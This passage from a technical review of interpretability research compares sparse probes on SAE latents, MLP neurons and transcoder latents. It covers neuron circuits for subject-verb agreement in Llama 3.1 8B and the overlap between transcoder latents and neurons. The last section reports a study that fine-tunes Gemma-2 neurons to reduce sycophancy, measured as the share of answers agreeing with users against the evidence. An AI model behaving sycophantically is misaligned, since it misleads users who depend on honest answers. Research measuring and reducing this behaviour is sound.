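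They corrected this by removing the component before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Yet the mean accuracy of probes on 20 latents changed by less than one point in every model tested, so the probing score does not reflect a large difference in how reproducible an SAE's most important latents are. Even after the correction, only 44–68% of all latents recurred, so a probe may select a latent that another training run would not have produced.

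### A circuit of about 200 neurons

The table above has no column for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of neurons with SAEs have often used the wrong vector. Earlier work on circuits (the sets of units that produce a given behaviour) treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as "neurons", although that output has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the values just after the nonlinearity and needed circuits about 100 times smaller.

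Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they set all neurons outside it to their average values and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is measured on the full model, and m(∅) on the model with every neuron set to its average. If the difference is 4 for the full model, 0 for the fully averaged model and 3.8 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. A perfect circuit scores 0 on this test.

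They chose neurons by estimated effect on the output, using 300 sentence pairs for each of four templates and testing on 40 more. Neurons did somewhat worse than SAE latents when a standard method was used to estimate effects, but the gap closed with RelP, which calculates gradients after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons (0.04%) gave nearly perfect results in both tests, though the abstract gives the number as on the order of 100.

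The number of neurons in a circuit is not comparable with k in a probe. A probe reads one layer, while a circuit can include neurons from every layer, and Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two units. One neuron might perfectly encode whether the subject is singular or plural, so a probe would need only k = 1, even if the model needs 200 neurons to use that information to choose the verb form. Conversely, a small circuit may consist of neurons that each carry only part of the information.

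The circuit is also small partly because the experiment keeps neurons outside it at their average values, which preserve what a template's sentences have in common, and leaves the attention layers working. The 200 neurons therefore only have to carry the difference between singular and plural. The result is still evidence about what the model uses.

Arora and colleagues applied the same method to 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. One neuron, whose description mentions state capitals, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons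 for a person to interpret easily. Picking 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions also makes the result look simpler than it is.

### Transcoder latents that match neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests neurons as inputs to probes. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input through a wide layer of mostly inactive latents. Researchers use transcoders as more interpretable substitutes for MLPs. In the models studied, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the paper treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

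The experiment used the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. The table shows mean AUCs for some of the models. It also shows how many tasks each side won by more than 0.005 with a single unit.

| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 | Tasks won at k = 1 (neurons / transcoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 | 79 / 15 |
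| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 70 / 18 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 83 / 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 | 87 / 8 |

Neurons scored higher in all nine model-transcoder pairs, at every k tested. They generally did so with fewer candidates, so a larger search cannot explain the result. However, the best layer for each task was chosen by its test score, which inflates the scores in both columns.

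The AUC may also favour neurons for a reason unrelated to concepts. The main text describes the neurons as thresholded, with all but the strongest set to zero, but a results table labels them as dense. If they were dense, each neuron had a graded value for almost every example, whereas a transcoder latent is exactly zero for most. If a latent is active for 60% of the positive examples and none of the negative ones, the other 40% of positives tie with the negatives at zero. Its AUC is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, even though every example that activates it is positive.

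Two-word phrases were the exception. For 1,500 phrases such as "social security", Gemma 3 4B's transcoders beat its neurons in all six early layers tested. With one unit, AUCs were 0.96 to 0.99 for transcoders and 0.85 to 0.89 for neurons. The text that most activated the chosen unit contained the phrase for 76% of phrases with transcoders and for none with neurons. As with Gurnee and colleagues' compound-word neurons, a good score therefore did not mean that a neuron was specific to the phrase. In Qwen 3 4B, two transcoders had similar AUCs, but the most activating text contained the phrase in 22% of cases for one and 3% for the other, so the probing score does not reliably identify phrase-specific latents either.

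Neurons compete so well partly because many transcoder latents are near-copies of them. The paper calls a latent a "neuron feature" if its input and output weights both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. About two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, 5.9% of latents were neuron features, but they accounted for 58% of all latent activations. In the 27B model, the figures were 37% and 83%. Neuron features are much less common in early layers, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that early layers use more superposition.

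In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron-like latents also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's similarity to the real MLP, measured by comparing how each output responds to a small change in each input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, 0.3 for the neuron-like latents alone and 0.05 for the other latents. This measure covers only small changes, so the other latents may matter when activations change more.

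The paper further argues that most reproducible latents are neuron-like. When two transcoders with a million latents started from different random weights, 22,000 latents recurred, and 10,500 of these matched neurons. But the result depends on the training method. With another method and 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred, while only about 13,000 matched neurons. Many stable latents therefore seem not to be copies of neurons, and the paper does not explain them.

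The results also do not show that neurons are monosemantic. A language model could match texts to neurons about as well as to transcoder latents when it saw only the strongest activations, but it did worse on neurons when it saw the full range. When translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma activated three polysemantic neurons, while transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons responded specifically to red. The three neurons for "social security" were combined in the same way, except that the probe added their activations instead of a transcoder.

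### What k counts

The same feature can thus need one latent, three MLP neurons, or almost two hundred coordinates of a hidden state if the axes are unrelated to the feature. Saying that a property needs "few" units is therefore ambiguous unless one also says which kind of unit.

A larger dictionary makes it easier for a probe to work with a small k. If the dictionary contained every possible direction, a 1-sparse probe could pick the one a dense probe would have learned, and the restriction would have no effect. A million random directions in 3,584 dimensions are far too few for this, since the closest one to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with it. So when one latent predicts a property well, SAE training has probably captured something about the activations, not merely provided many directions to choose from.

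An MLP neuron has the same form as an SAE latent, but the model computes the neuron's value and passes it to later layers, whereas the latent exists only in the SAE. A 1-sparse probe on neurons therefore identifies a quantity the model computes, though perhaps for another purpose. A 1-sparse probe on latents doesn't show whether the model uses the latent's combination of activations as a unit.

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) show how easily the unit of analysis can change within one experiment. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user against the evidence, by fine-tuning only the relevant neurons of Gemma-2-2B and 9B. They trained a probe on SAE latents and used the SAE's decoder to convert its weights into one weight per coordinate of the MLP's input. They then selected the coordinates that made up 20% of the total absolute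 weight, about 3% of all coordinates, a method similar to Dalvi and colleagues' weight mass. But these "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that enters the MLP, not MLP units. A single latent's direction can involve every coordinate, so a probe that uses few latents can still depend on many coordinates.

The evidence that the SAE helped is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues give two conflicting comparisons of probe accuracy: 93–100% with latents against 100% without them, and 80% with latents against about 60% without. In the 2B model, fine-tuning on the selected coordinates reduced sycophantic answers from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but raised them from 50% to 80% on politics. When an ordinary probe selected the coordinates, the rates after fine-tuning were 50%, 54% and 86%, respectively. The SAE improved the outcome by at most seven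 points on these tests. The baselines did not include an equally large random set of coordinates, so it is unclear how much either selection mattered.
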